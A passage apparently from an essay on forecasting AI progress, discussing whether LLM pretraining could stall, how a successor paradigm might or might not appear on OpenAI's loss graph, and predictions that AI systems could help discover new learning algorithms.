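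She might reasonably change her mind more about what happens later. A stall would give investors and laboratories a stronger reason to try something else, and Alexander expects laboratories to turn to alternatives they already have. But OpenAI's base models barely improved for almost three years, and the company got most of its gains from post-training. LLM developers got through that period without a new paradigm, and pretraining then began to improve again.

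A successor could also arrive while pretraining was going well. The small group that Byrnes imagines would have no effect on OpenAI's graph, which might fall steadily until the group's system overtook LLMs. If Greenblatt is right and laboratories absorb the new method, it might appear on the graph as an especially good year for pretraining. The steep fall in 2026 is not evidence that this has happened, since more compute and ordinary research could explain it, but readers could not distinguish a new method from those causes using the published numbers.

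Pachocki notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and says AI systems could rapidly produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If one of those advances were a new learning algorithm, LLMs would have helped find their own successor, and the loss on OpenAI's graph would probably keep falling.
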